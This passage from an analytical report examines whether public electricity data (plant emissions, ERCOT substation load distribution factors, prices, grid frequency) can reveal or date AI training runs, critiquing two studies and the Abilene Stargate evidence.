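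### Other explanations for the coal increase

Fuel prices are one possibility. When natural gas gets more expensive, operators run coal plants more and gas plants less. A price change that affected every coal plant equally would cancel out in the comparison, but plants respond differently depending on their costs and how much gas generation they compete with. Choi controlled for weather, local economic conditions and the usual fuel mix, but didn't list fuel prices as a control.

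The estimates for Oklahoma's gas plants weakly fit the explanation that coal was replacing gas, which would require no new demand. For the seven close gas plants that ran regularly, estimated emissions were below the comparison group's in all four months. The estimates range from −0.33 to −0.63 in logarithms, with standard errors of about 0.6 to 0.7, so they could easily be due to chance.

Another possibility is that a plant returned from an outage. The two Oklahoma coal plants have an average capacity of 734 MW. If the output figures in Choi's summary are daily averages, as their size implies, the plants appear to have been running at about a quarter of that capacity. One plant coming back from a long repair could add several hundred megawatts. The thesis doesn't include outage records, so it can't rule this out.

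The standard errors are also hard to trust because there are only two treated plants. Choi calculated them by bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the plants. Two plants provide very little information about how often a coal plant's output doubles for unrelated reasons. A more informative check would be to take each of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 distant plants, pretend the data center was next to them, and count how many pairs showed an increase at least as large as the treated pair's. Choi's thesis does not include such a check.

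Choi addresses other customers near the data centers. In Oklahoma, a crypto-mining company in the same industrial park started with 10 MW in the second quarter of 2022, after the presumed training period. An electric-vehicle company was still planning its factory, and the older industrial tenants had steady demand. This is useful evidence about the park, but the coal plants sold into the whole Southwest Power Pool, so the extra demand could have come from anywhere in a much larger area.

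Choi also argues that the hourly pattern fits training, which needs constant power day and night. The gap between daytime and night-time output narrowed slightly at the Oklahoma coal plants in February 2022, and it narrowed at Iowa's gas plants from June to August 2023. But at Iowa's coal plants it widened in May, the first month of the presumed period. Coal plants also tend to run through the night whenever they are cheap enough to keep on, so steady output is weak evidence of who is using the power.

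Choi considers the emissions estimates a likely lower bound, because Google may have moved other computing to different regions and earlier training in Oklahoma could have raised the baseline. Both are possible, but they would make the true effect even larger, and the estimate is already far larger than the chips could account for. The baseline problem does matter for detection, because any busy AI campus would have it. Choi left Oklahoma out of the Gemini analysis because training there after PaLM had been too continuous to provide a clean "before" period.

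### Nineteen model releases

*Certificates without Electrons?* takes a broader approach, examining hourly output from several thousand US fossil-fuel generators between 2021 and 2023, around the dates of 19 AI model releases. It counts generators as treated if they were within 20 miles of an AI data center linked to the company that released the model. The combined dataset has 35.6 million generator-hours, about 900,000 of them from treated generators.

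Because the releases happened at different times, ordinary difference-in-differences might use a generator near one company's data center as an untreated comparison for a later release, even though AI work there had already raised its output. The researchers therefore built a separate comparison for each release, using only generators not yet affected, and pooled the results. They also adjusted for electricity prices, using natural gas prices and generators' fuel efficiency to isolate supply-side price changes.

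They estimated that a treated generator produced 6.33 MW more two months before a release and 5.20 MW more two months after it, or about 3% and 2% of the average output of 218 MW. They attribute the first increase to training and the second to inference.

Both figures are relative to the month just before the release, so a positive estimate for two months before means that output was higher in that month than in the baseline month. If nearby generators happened to run about 6 MW below normal in the baseline month, the analysis would show an increase both before and after it, even without any AI activity.

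The researchers' interpretation implies that training raised demand two months before a release, demand fell the next month, and inference then raised it again. A particular model could follow that sequence, but it is less likely as an average across 19 releases, because training runs end at different times before release and companies usually have other work for their chips when a run finishes.

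### Can a rise before release count as training?

The pre-release increase also conflicts with the test that is supposed to validate the method. Difference-in-differences is credible only if the treated and comparison groups followed the same trend before treatment, so an earlier difference usually suggests that the comparison is unreliable. The researchers instead interpret the pre-release difference as the effect of training.

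They reasonably proposed looking for unrelated trends in still earlier months, before training would have started. But the published results go back only two months before the release, and one of those months is the baseline. That leaves a single estimate to serve as both the evidence of training and the check on earlier trends.

The reported statistics are hard to reconcile too. The test for earlier trends gives a chi-squared value of 0.99 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.32), so the estimate it tested was about one standard error from zero. The researchers took this as support for parallel trends. Yet they report the 6.33 MWh increase as significant at p < 0.001, which requires an estimate more than three standard errors from zero. The two results contradict each other if they concern the same estimate, but they may come from different samples, because the researchers ran some tests after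 matching treated generators with similar untreated ones.

Only one of the five entries in the paper's table of verified dates is a training date. It is for Code Llama, a programming model from Meta, and is accurate only to the month. The other four entries, for GPT-3, Claude 2.1, PaLM and Llama 2, give the launch date of a public service. A separate table lists confirmed training locations for GPT-4, PaLM and three other models. PaLM is the only model in both tables, and its verified date is March 14, 2023, more than a year after Choi's presumed training period ended. The main analysis mostly uses publication dates, which for PaLM would be April 2022, much closer to training.

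The training locations are also uncertain. For each release, the researchers treated all of the company's AI data centers, including rented ones, as potentially active, so a frontier run at one site would be averaged with many sites where nothing had changed. They acknowledge that training may have happened at sites missing from their data and that inference may have been spread differently.

The size of this effect can also be roughly checked. About 900,000 treated generator-hours across 19 releases, each with a five-month window, works out to around 13 treated generators per release, so an extra 6.33 MW at each would total about 80 MW. EPRI estimates that the largest runs in early 2025 needed roughly 100 MW. If power grew 2.27 times a year, the largest runs in mid-2022 would have needed only about 13 MW. The 80 MW total is less implausible than Choi's result, but still several times too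 large for a typical run of the period.

This problem is worse in the paper's stricter samples, where the estimated effects are about ten times larger than the main estimates. Restricting the analysis to confirmed training locations gave an average effect of 74 MWh, and using verified release dates gave 63 MWh. The paper describes this as the expected attenuation, but attenuation would make the effects smaller. Better location data could strengthen a real effect by removing inactive sites, but an extra 74 MW at every generator near a site is much more than the training runs of those years could have drawn.

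The placebo tests don't settle the matter. The researchers assigned the releases random dates in one test and random locations in the other, and report p = 1.00 for all three outcomes in both. If these are ordinary p-values for the placebo effects, they should be scattered between 0 and 1, so getting exactly 1.00 every time is strange. If they are instead the share of random assignments with an effect at least as large as the real one, then every random assignment matched or beat the real result. A histogram of the placebo estimates, with 6.33 MWh marked on it, would resolve this, but the paper does not include one.

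Both studies have another weakness that better dates would not fix. A grid operator meets extra demand from the cheapest available plants, which may be distant ones in the comparison group. The nearby plants would then show little change, and the effect would appear in the comparison group instead. Total demand is a more direct outcome to measure, because a campus's consumption counts toward its own area's total whichever plant supplies it.

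### Prices, power quality and frequency

*Certificates without Electrons?* also reports that AI raised wholesale electricity prices by up to 25% in one PJM zone. The researchers did not detect this increase in the price data. They calculated it from their estimate of extra demand and from the supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%:

percentage change in price = percentage change in demand ÷ supply elasticity

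The paper lists an elasticity of 31.64 and a price increase of 25.39% for the most affected zone, ComEd around Chicago. By this formula, demand would have grown by about 800%. Either the labels or the calculation is wrong, and either way the figure does not show that AI activity is visible in prices.

The same paper finds worse power quality (more surges, sags and interruptions) in utility areas with AI data centers after a model's release. The data are monthly and come from a company's sensors. The main analysis can't be used to find a training run because it compares the periods before and after a release, and training has normally finished before the release.

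Outsiders might also look for training runs in grid frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in North America and rises briefly when demand suddenly falls. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes two events in which data centers abruptly switched to backup power. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz when about 1.5 GW of demand was lost in 2024, and at 60.092 Hz when 3.9 GW was lost in 2026. At a similar ratio, an instant change of 300 MW would move frequency by less than 0.01 Hz, which is smaller than its ordinary fluctuations. Generators would correct the change within minutes, so a run that took several minutes to reach full power would barely affect frequency. Frequency is also nearly the same across an interconnected grid, so it would give little indication of where the change happened.

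The clearest identification of an individual data center's behavior comes from a utility's private sensors. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) investigated power swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line in Dominion Energy's territory in July 2025. The swings repeated about every 2.5 seconds and looked like a grid fault because they became noticeable after another line went out of service. Using measurements taken many times a second at several substations, the team traced them to one data center rated at 100 MW. Earlier records showed the same swings before the outage, which had only concentrated them on one line.

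The team did not establish what the computers were doing. Over roughly a year of data, the site's load switched among several rhythms, each lasting at least several days, and the 2.5-second pattern appeared only after almost a year. The nearest power plant, which has a capacity of 700 MW, showed no relevant response because the network had spread the swings over many lines. This finding is about changes lasting seconds, so it doesn't rule out a plant running more for months when demand rises. It does show how quickly one customer's effect can become indistinguishable from those of its neighbors, even in a utility's own data.

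### What a convincing result would need

A good test would start with a developer's own records of when a run began and ended, which site it used and how much power it drew. The run would also need to be large enough to detect, such as a 400 MW run that is the first job on new chips in ERCOT's West zone, where the minimum detectable step at a known date is about 200 MW. Before looking at the demand data, the analyst would write down the expected change, the weather model and the comparison period.

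The estimated increase in demand would then have to be close to the chips' expected power draw. An increase of 350 or 450 MW would support the claim, while an increase of 4,000 MW would count against it, even if it were statistically significant. If the chips went idle after the run, demand should also fall by about the same amount. The analyst would also publish the results of the same test on other dates and in other zones, and check for other causes, such as storms, new factories and changes in reporting.

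Even a perfect match would show only that a load of the right size had appeared at the right time. Electrical measurements taken at the campus itself may not be enough to identify the cause of a change in load. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that two different causes of a sudden drop in a data center's demand can produce identical voltage and current at the grid connection. If demand falls by 20%, a fifth of the equipment may have switched to backup power, or all of it may still be connected and doing less work. Very fast measurements can sometimes distinguish the two, but otherwise the utility needs data on the computing itself. An hourly regional total contains much less information than measurements at the campus, so evidence that the work was training would have to come from the developer or another source.

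The strongest test would be blind. Someone with access to a developer's records could give an analyst 12 possible starting months for each of three runs and ask which is correct. An analyst guessing at random would get all three right about once in 1,700 attempts.

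## Can finer public data show a single data-center campus?

In Texas, public data can show a single campus, at least roughly. ERCOT publishes figures that divide demand among individual substations, the sites where high-voltage lines connect to local customers. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, used them in August to show that demand at two substations next to OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene had risen by about 400 MW since 2025. A campus that large can have substations almost to itself, so its demand is mostly separate from the household demand that hides it in zonal data. However, the figures come from ERCOT's models, and nobody appears to have used them to determine when a training run took place.

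### Load distribution factors

A load distribution factor is the share of an area's load assigned to one point on the grid. ERCOT publishes these factors and needs them for its day-ahead market, in which companies buy electricity for a whole load zone. To check that the purchases won't overload any line, ERCOT has to assume where in the zone customers will use the power. ERCOT's *Current Day Reports XSD v7.1* (2025) lists the factors as report NP4-159, along with prices at individual points on the grid and load by weather zone.

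The rule behind the current method, in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2020), requires ERCOT to post hourly factors every day. ERCOT calculates them with its load-forecasting models, so each factor is a forecast of where customers will use power. Actual demand still influences the factors because ERCOT checks its forecasts and corrects errors. ERCOT can also change the factors when it expects unusual weather, a holiday or a change in how the grid is connected.

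An analyst can turn a factor into megawatts with one multiplication:

load at a substation = factor × load of the area

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area uses 1,500 MW at 3 a.m. and a substation's factor is 0.20. Multiplying them gives an estimated substation load of 300 MW. At 3 p.m. the area uses 2,500 MW and the factor is 0.12, which again gives 300 MW. The factor fell by 40% only because air conditioning raised demand elsewhere in the area, so an analyst should look for changes in the estimated megawatts rather than in the factor. The area's load and the factors must also cover the same territory, since ERCOT's load zones and weather zones have different boundaries. Modo Energy's *ERCOT Demand*, which documents a commercial forecasting model, similarly combines zonal load with substation factors from ERCOT's long-term planning data.

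The estimate is wrong when a factor is out of date. If a campus behind the same invented substation adds 300 MW overnight, the area's load at 3 a.m. rises to 1,800 MW and the substation's true load is 600 MW. With the old factor of 0.20, the estimate is 360 MW. The other 240 MW is wrongly assigned to the rest of the area until the factor in ERCOT's model is raised to 0.33. An analyst who took the date of that correction as the start of the new load could be days or weeks late.

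Older factors are even worse for dating changes in load. *Generating and Maintaining Load Distribution Factor Library from PI Historian* (Adams, 2010) describes how ERCOT staff chose typical cold, mild and hot days and averaged the load at each point for every hour. The loads came from the state estimator, software that combines measurements from across the grid to estimate conditions at each point. Staff could then use one set of factors for months, and new loads got a value of zero for two weeks. They also checked any value above 60 MW as a possible error, and any large AI campus would now exceed that limit.

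ERCOT's *Revise Load Distribution Factors Report Posting Frequency* (2016) limited posting to when the factors changed. The board approved the switch to daily factors in August 2020, according to ERCOT's *Load Distribution Factor Process Update* (2020), but the change had to wait for new software. Anyone searching the archive needs to know which method produced each day's figures, because the switch could create a step in the data.

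The public files also leave out private use networks, sites such as refineries where generators and customers share a connection to the grid. If ERCOT classed a campus with its own power plant as a private use network, the published factors would not include the campus's load.

### The Abilene observation

FactSet compared the highest hourly load at each substation in 2026 with its highest in 2025. The combined increase of about 400 MW at the two Abilene substations was the largest new load in Texas up to late August, and a third of the 1.2 GW planned for the campus. The campus started operating in September 2025, so its total draw was probably higher than 400 MW.

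Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) is a useful comparison because it relies on satellite and drone images, company statements and regulatory filings instead of electricity data. The table shows its estimates of IT power. The last column shows a rough maximum for the whole facility, including cooling, calculated by dividing the planned 1.2 GW equally among the eight buildings.

| Estimated date | Buildings operating | IT power | Rough maximum for the facility |
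|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 150 MW |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 300 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 600 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 900 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,200 MW |

Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, the maximum rose by about 300 MW, somewhat less than FactSet's increase. But the second building opened only a week before the end of 2025, so it may have added little to that year's peak. Counting it among the new buildings raises the expected increase to 450 MW. Some equipment in the fifth and sixth buildings may also have been running by late August.

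Epoch AI also describes a 200 MW substation that was large enough for the first two buildings, and a 1 GW substation nearly complete in January 2026. These are probably the two that FactSet examined. If so, the 2025 peak was at most about 200 MW, and the campus had reached between 400 and 600 MW by August. That range fits four buildings reasonably well, although neither source had meter readings from the campus.

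Yearly maximums are unreliable because a single badly modeled hour can determine them. Adding the maximums of two substations can also overstate their combined load if they peaked at different times. This effect is small for large Texas customers as a group. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reports that their individual peaks in one month added up to 3,883 MW, while their highest simultaneous load was 3,801 MW. For a campus that runs day and night, average night-time load over a month would be a more reliable measure.

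FactSet could attribute the Abilene increase to a data center because it knew what stood next to the substations. The same data showed increases from an expansion of the Corpus Christi gas-liquefaction plant and from Steel Dynamics' mill in Sinton. A year earlier, in *Data Center Power Demand Begins to Surge Across the U.S*, Fugita (2025) found three Texas substations with an average modeled load above 500 MW. One supplied the Freeport gas-liquefaction terminal, another an IREN data center in Childress, and the third Riot Platforms' Bitcoin mine in Rockdale. In each case, the location identifies the customer, but not which computations a data center is running.

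### Could the same data date a run?

FactSet's analysis shows a campus drawing power at a known address. It compares two years and does not date the start or end of any training run. But the factors are published daily, so an analyst could follow the two substations day by day.

Random variation in demand would be much less of a problem in finer data than in zonal data. With 30 days on each side of a known date and the autocorrelation assumed earlier, the minimum detectable step is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the hourly residual. If that standard deviation were 20 MW at a substation (an invented figure), the minimum step would be about 16 MW, or 32 MW for a search across many dates. Even a run that replaced other work and raised demand by only 60 MW would be detectable. The corresponding thresholds in ERCOT's West load zone were 200 and 390 MW.

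This calculation assumes that the factors follow real changes quickly. An analyst could test that by counting the days between a publicly dated event, such as a maintenance shutdown at the Sinton mill, and the resulting fall in modeled load. The analyst could correct for a delay that was always about a week, but if the delay varied from two days to a month, the analyst could date a run only to within several weeks.

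The campus's own growth is harder to remove. Epoch AI lists two new buildings as starting operation in May, two in September and two in November, and each pair could add about 300 MW. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* (2026) reports that the first two buildings were already handling both training and inference by February, so a new training run there could have replaced existing work while the newer buildings were raising total demand.

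On-site generation can also make a training run look as if it has ended when it hasn't. Grid Status counted ten gas turbines at Abilene with a combined capacity of 368 MW. If the campus were using 600 MW and all ten turbines ran at full capacity, its draw from the grid would fall to 232 MW while the chips kept running. The construction company, Crusoe, calls the turbines backup power, but Grid Status expects the operator to run them more in summer and winter, when grid power is expensive. An analyst who saw a sudden drop would have to check prices and, if possible, the turbines' output before concluding that a run had ended.

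### Delayed dispatch data and local prices

After a 60-day delay, ERCOT releases detailed records from security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), the program that sets the output of individual power plants every few minutes. Grid Status used these records to check Crusoe's claim that Abilene's wind power often goes to waste because supply exceeds demand. It calculated how much more electricity could have come from wind farms west of Abilene, including some on the same 345-kilovolt network as the campus. A lot of wind power did go unused, especially in spring, but even in the weeks with the most unused wind, the completed campus would have needed other power too.

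The analysis measured wind farms and used the campus's planned demand. SCED data can show a customer directly only if that customer has registered to adjust its demand in ERCOT's market, as some Bitcoin mines have. A campus that registered the same way could appear in the data after 60 days. For other campuses, an analyst could at most look for a lasting fall in unused wind nearby, but calmer weather, a repaired transmission line or a new battery could cause the same fall.

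Local prices are available sooner, but they are a poor measure of load. Abilene is near a bottleneck between the windy west of Texas and the cities farther east. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wind farms west of a bottleneck can produce 1,300 MW, local customers use 200 MW and the lines can carry 1,000 MW east. The other 100 MW can be neither used locally nor sent east, so the local price drops to about zero while customers to the east pay $30 per MWh.

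A new 150 MW campus on the western side would use up the surplus, so the lines would no longer be full and the local price would rise to $30. A 110 MW campus would have the same effect on the price, and so would a 400 MW campus, as long as the power flowing into the area met no other limit. On a calm day with uncongested lines, none of the three would create a local price difference. Prices can therefore suggest that something near a bottleneck has changed, but they give only a rough idea of its size.

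Prices also depend on how much supply is available. ERCOT's demand reached a record 91,090 MW on July 22, 2026, yet FactSet found that day-ahead prices from July 21 to August 23 averaged only 15% above those in the rest of the summer. In PJM, prices were 90% higher during a similar stretch of near-record demand. FactSet suggests that Texas's new batteries and solar farms may have helped keep prices stable. A large campus could open in such a market without much effect on the average price.

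### What ERCOT keeps confidential

ERCOT has much better information than it publishes. ERCOT's *The Value of Mapping Electric Service Identifier* (2025) explains that the record for each customer connection includes the substation that feeds it, and that ERCOT receives meter data from competitive retailers. ERCOT could therefore add up actual consumption at many substations. Its market rules, as published in August (ERCOT, 2026), prevent it from releasing most of this detail.

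| Information | When confidentiality ends |
|---|---|
| Metered load of a named customer or connection | No expiry date |
| Metered load of a named electricity retailer | After 180 days |
| Number of connections served by a named retailer | After 365 days |
| Most operating data for a named power plant | After 60 days |
| Detailed grid maps and coordinates of equipment | No general expiry date |

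The rules exempt information that ERCOT must post under its other rules. This is presumably why ERCOT can publish a factor for a substation with only one customer, even though the factor reveals roughly how much that customer uses. The rules also allow ERCOT to release the data behind its grid models, which may include estimates of a particular load's peak and off-peak demand, though these estimates are not an hourly record.

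The 180-day rule could also expose a campus through its retailer's data. After 180 days, ERCOT must publish each retailer's metered load for each load zone and 15-minute settlement interval. If a campus were a retailer's only customer in a zone, the retailer's load there would be the campus's metered demand, apart from small adjustments. The number of connections the retailer served, which loses its protection after a year, could help confirm this. An analyst would have to save the load data promptly, because ERCOT keeps it available for only six months. It is not clear whether any large AI campus buys its electricity this way, but such a series would be far better for dating a run than modeled factors.

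In its large-load update, ERCOT also combines categories with fewer than five customers to protect their data. Butler gives demand totals for each type of customer but doesn't name sites. Butler reports that data centers in the competitive retail areas had approval for 2,805 MW in February 2025 but had never drawn more than 1,397 MW. An analyst who used a site's approved capacity as its actual load could easily be wrong by a factor of two. ERCOT officials declined to comment specifically on Stargate when Argus Media asked about it.

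Restrictions on maps make it harder to find where a substation in the data is. Satellite images and planning documents can help, since the rules permit maps of small parts of the grid. Working out how power flows between places is much harder because federal regulators keep the necessary data confidential, as Choi found.

### How fine the data are outside Texas

Any grid operator that prices electricity at many points needs a way to divide a zone's demand among them, but it doesn't have to publish the results. The *Load distribution factor release report* from CAISO, California's grid operator, limits release to points that the local utility has identified as having more than one retail customer, and users must sign a non-disclosure agreement. This policy excludes data for a campus with its own connection point.

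It is less clear how much substation detail PJM, MISO and SPP release, and the Abilene observation has no well-known equivalent in their areas. Their zonal demand data could still reveal a campus in a small enough zone. According to Grid Status, demand in PJM's Penelec zone in Pennsylvania peaked at 2,896 MW in June 2025, so a 400 MW campus would equal about 14% of that peak.

MISO's figures are much coarser around Meta's Hyperion campus, under construction in Louisiana. Grid Status reports that MISO publishes one combined load figure, which peaked at about 33.3 GW in 2025, for three zones covering parts of Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Hyperion's first data center, planned at more than 2.5 GW, would equal about 7.5% of that peak. A 400 MW run there would equal only 1.2%, even if it were the first job on new chips.

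## Can the data tell training from other loads, or rule it out?

Hourly demand data is rarely enough to distinguish training from other large loads. A 200 MW jump in demand could be a training run, a new data-center hall serving chatbot users, a crypto mine or a gas-export plant restarting after repairs, and any of these can then stay near one level for weeks. The absence of a jump is only weak evidence that no training run took place, because a run may take over chips that were already busy or use electricity generated on site.

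### Other loads that produce the same step

The Freeport plant on the Texas coast, which liquefies natural gas for export, shows how closely a factory's power demand can resemble that of a training run. Other US plants of this kind drive their compressors with gas turbines, but Freeport uses electric motors. GE Power Conversion (2022) puts the motors' total rating at 675 MW, or 225 MW for each of the plant's three production lines, called trains. Argus Media's *CenterPoint upgrades grid to serve Freeport LNG* reports an expected increase in power demand of 656 MW, most of it supplied by the public grid.

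Each of Freeport LNG's three liquefaction trains can stop and restart separately. In July 2025, a compressor problem shut one train on a Tuesday night, and by Thursday the plant was on track to take in more gas, according to Reuters (2025). If the train had been running near full power, demand in the area would have fallen by about 200 MW and recovered within a few days. Two months earlier, a power supply interruption had shut all three trains at once, which could have cut demand by more than 600 MW, based on the outage described in Gas Processing News' *Freeport LNG export plant in Texas US on track to exit outage* (2025).

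Restarting a liquefaction train after a longer repair would produce much the same step in demand as starting a 200 MW training run. An analyst could exclude Freeport fairly easily, because the company reports shutdowns to the state's environmental regulator and gas traders follow its intake closely. Most factories attract far less attention, so they would be harder to exclude.

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, describes how the main types of large customer use power. It also reproduces an ERCOT analysis of the data centers on its grid, in which demand at cloud computing sites rose and fell with demand on the whole system, while demand at sites that mainly store data stayed fairly level. The table combines these descriptions with what is known about training.

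| Load | Usual hourly pattern | What might distinguish it from training |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Nearly level for weeks | |
| AI inference | Follows users' daily and weekly routines | Lower demand at night |
| Cloud computing | Follows overall grid demand | Lower demand at night |
| Cloud storage | Nearly level | Usually a smaller site |
| Crypto mine | Level in normal conditions | Deep cuts when power is expensive or a grid peak is likely |
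| Electric arc furnaces at a steel mill | Batches of melting with pauses between them | Large changes within a day |
| Smelter that uses electrolysis | Nearly level, because the process needs steady power | Little in the hourly pattern |
| Gas liquefaction | Nearly level between outages | Steps the size of one train, at a known site |
| Hydrogen plant | Level, or varying with power prices and renewable supply | Cuts when power is expensive |
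| New data hall | One step or several | Nothing, until its later pattern is clear |

Several of these loads are as steady as training, so a flat profile rules out only some of the alternatives. A crypto mine is especially hard to exclude outside the summer, because its operator then has fewer reasons to switch it off.

The size of a load helps a little in identifying it. Many conventional data centers draw less than 30 MW, according to a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) white paper that Eubanks (2025) submitted to Missouri's utility regulator in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks*. A single site that small couldn't cause a 300 MW step. Hydrogen plants are also an unlikely explanation in Texas for now, since Butler lists only 30 MW of observed hydrogen demand in early 2025.

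Connection records can show which large customers are coming to an area, but they don't reliably show when those customers' demand will arrive. ERCOT had approved 7,502 MW of large loads to start drawing power by August 2025, but their individual observed peaks that month added up to only 3,694 MW, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview August 2025* (2025). An analyst who matched a step in demand to the nearest approval date could easily pick the wrong customer.

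### Training and inference at hourly resolution

Published descriptions of training seem to conflict because they cover different timescales. Meier and colleagues call its power use highly variable, but they are mostly concerned with changes over seconds. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* compares training at hourly resolution to a large, steady industrial load. The rapid changes would identify training better, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, needed at least two readings a second to find them in simulated data. An hourly series has one value for every 7,200 readings taken at that rate.

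The obvious test with hourly data is whether a load falls at night. Engineers measure how flat a load is by its load factor, average power divided by peak power. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) used example days with load factors of 98.7% for training, 95.4% for mixed use and 92.3% for inference. At a campus with a peak of 300 MW, the training day would average 296 MW and the inference day 277 MW.

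These profiles come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Shape Maker* (2026), a program that generates hypothetical loads from settings such as the baseline, the peak and the amount of random variation. The difference between the load factors therefore reflects assumptions about training and inference, not measurements of them.

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes a much stronger daily cycle, with inference using 90 to 100% of capacity during business hours and 45 to 50% in the early morning. At those rates, a 300 MW inference campus would use about 140 MW less at night, compared with only about 46 MW less if the 92.3% load factor is right and demand follows a smooth wave.

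Whether an outsider could see either cycle depends on the noise in the area. Suppose an analyst subtracts each night's demand from demand 12 hours later, then compares the average difference in the 30 days before a new load appeared with the average in the 30 days after. For ERCOT's West zone, using the residual of 250 MW and the correlation of 0.95 assumed earlier, and treating the days as independent:

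- error in one day's difference: 250 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95¹²)) ≈ 240 MW
- error in the change between the two averages: 240 × √(2/30) ≈ 62 MW
- smallest daily cycle the test would reliably find: (1.64 + 0.84) × 62 ≈ 150 MW

Even the stronger cycle is slightly below that threshold. Detecting the 46 MW cycle would take about 11 months of data on each side, and the daily pattern of all other customers' demand would have to stay the same, apart from changes the model could predict.

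Data for a single substation would make the test much easier. If the residual were 20 MW, as assumed earlier, the threshold would be about 12 MW, and either version of the inference cycle would clearly exceed it. But a daily cycle in ERCOT's substation factors could come from the forecasting model rather than from real consumption, so the analyst would first have to check that the factors reproduce the daily pattern of a site whose consumption is known.

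The lack of a daily cycle wouldn't prove that the load was training either. In simulations of a data center serving users, Vercellino and colleagues found that power demand rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., but this pattern faded when the servers were busier. Once every server is fully occupied, more requests make users wait longer but don't increase the site's power use, so a company short of chips could run an inference campus at nearly constant power all day.

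### Stops and starts

Long stoppages might be a more distinctive sign of training, because a training run uses thousands of chips for one job. Meier and colleagues report that a single failed machine can stop a whole run, removing 30 to 50% of its active load, and that this can happen tens of times a day. Inference servers mostly handle separate requests, so when one fails the others keep working.

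Most of these stops are too short to find in hourly data, even when they are frequent. If a 300 MW run lost 40% of its power twenty times in a day, for 10 minutes each time, the day's average would fall by about 17 MW, so the stops would mainly make the run look slightly smaller.

Even a stoppage of several hours would be hard to find in a zone's total. Halting a 300 MW run would cut demand by 230 MW, which is only 1.5 times the error calculated earlier for comparing hours within a day in the West zone, so the drop could easily be chance. In the Houston zone, it could also be one liquefaction train shutting down at Freeport LNG.

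A training run split among several sites might leave a more unusual pattern because, according to Meier and colleagues, when a fault disconnects one of the data centers, the others pause too. Local weather or a factory outage would not easily explain simultaneous drops in demand in distant areas. But the pause would have to last long enough to affect hourly averages, and a network or software failure could also interrupt other kinds of computing in several places at once.

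The start of a run is no more distinctive in hourly data. The NERC white paper includes a rare recording of a 50 MW block of a 200 MW AI training data center starting a run. Over the few minutes recorded, power changed very quickly during the start and kept jumping up and down as training continued. In hourly data, the same event would appear as a step of at most 50 MW, without the detail that makes the recording recognizable as training.

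### Campuses that do several kinds of work

Mixing training with other work can remove what little difference remains between their demand patterns. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied 155,410 processors in 17 Alibaba clusters over 185 days. The processors handled training, development work, inference for waiting users and inference that could run at any time. Their total demand, including cooling, averaged about 56 MW. When averaged by time of day, it varied by only 3% between the lowest and highest hours.

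The next table applies each pattern to a 300 MW campus. The figures for the two load factors assume that demand follows a smooth wave.

| Pattern | Fall from the highest hour to the lowest |
|---|---|
| Inference that drops to 45–50% of capacity overnight | about 140 MW |
| Inference with a load factor of 92.3% | about 46 MW |
| Alibaba's mixed work | about 9 MW |
| Training with a load factor of 98.7% | about 8 MW |

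On these figures, an outsider could not tell mixed work from training, even with substation data.

Alibaba's trace records real workloads but not their power use, so Li calculated power from each chip's type and activity. The calculation assumes that a chip serving users draws at least 43% of its rated power, even when lightly used. If the true minimum is lower, demand would vary more over the day than Li calculated. Combining 17 clusters also smooths the total, although less than it might have, because the clusters tended to rise and fall together, as Li found.

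Growth could easily cause a false alarm. In the same data, average demand rose in steps as Alibaba added capacity, from 46 MW in the first week to 64 MW in the last. A frontier campus that grew by the same 39% from 300 MW would add about 117 MW, in steps that an analyst could mistake for new training runs.

### Power that the published figures leave out

On-site generation can make a run look smaller than it is, or keep it out of public demand data altogether, depending on what the balancing authority meters. Suppose a campus uses 600 MW, of which its own gas plant supplies 250 MW. Published demand includes the full 600 MW if the authority counts the plant's output as generation, but only the 350 MW drawn from the grid if it does not meter the plant.

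A change in metering could therefore create a false step in the demand data. If the authority began counting the plant halfway through the year, demand would appear to rise by 250 MW even though the campus was using no more power.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build their own power supply. Li notes that a large campus can be ready in about two years, while the substations and transmission lines it needs can take five to ten. A campus might run on its own generators until its grid connection is finished. Grid demand would jump when the connection opened, possibly months after the first training run began.

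There appears to be no current public total for the AI capacity powered this way, so it is hard to estimate how many runs are missing from demand data. The effect can be large at one site, since the backup gas turbines at OpenAI's Abilene campus could supply about 31% of the 1,200 MW planned for its first phase. S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025) also reports that the head of Lancium, the site's developer, described plans for what would probably be the country's largest solar project and largest battery. Some of the campus's consumption may not count as demand if those projects supply it directly, but all of it will if they sell their power through the grid.

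*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* discusses training campuses that can run as electrical islands, disconnected from the public grid. While a campus is disconnected, a training run there would not show up in the area's demand data, however large it is.

Batteries mostly change the hourly pattern. If a campus with a constant load of 300 MW charges a battery at 100 MW for four hours around midday and discharges it at 100 MW for four hours in the evening, its draw from the grid will range from 200 to 400 MW. A level training load would then have a stronger daily cycle than either version of inference. The campus's daily average would still be 300 MW, apart from energy lost in the battery, so daily averages are safer to compare than individual hours.

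On-site supply may also affect power quality. *Certificates without Electrons?* found that power quality declined after AI model releases, but that the decline reversed at sites with their own generation. The researchers suggest that on-site plants absorb sudden increases in demand. That is plausible, but their monthly data can't show how much hourly demand such plants remove from public figures.

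### Data centers that cut power on request

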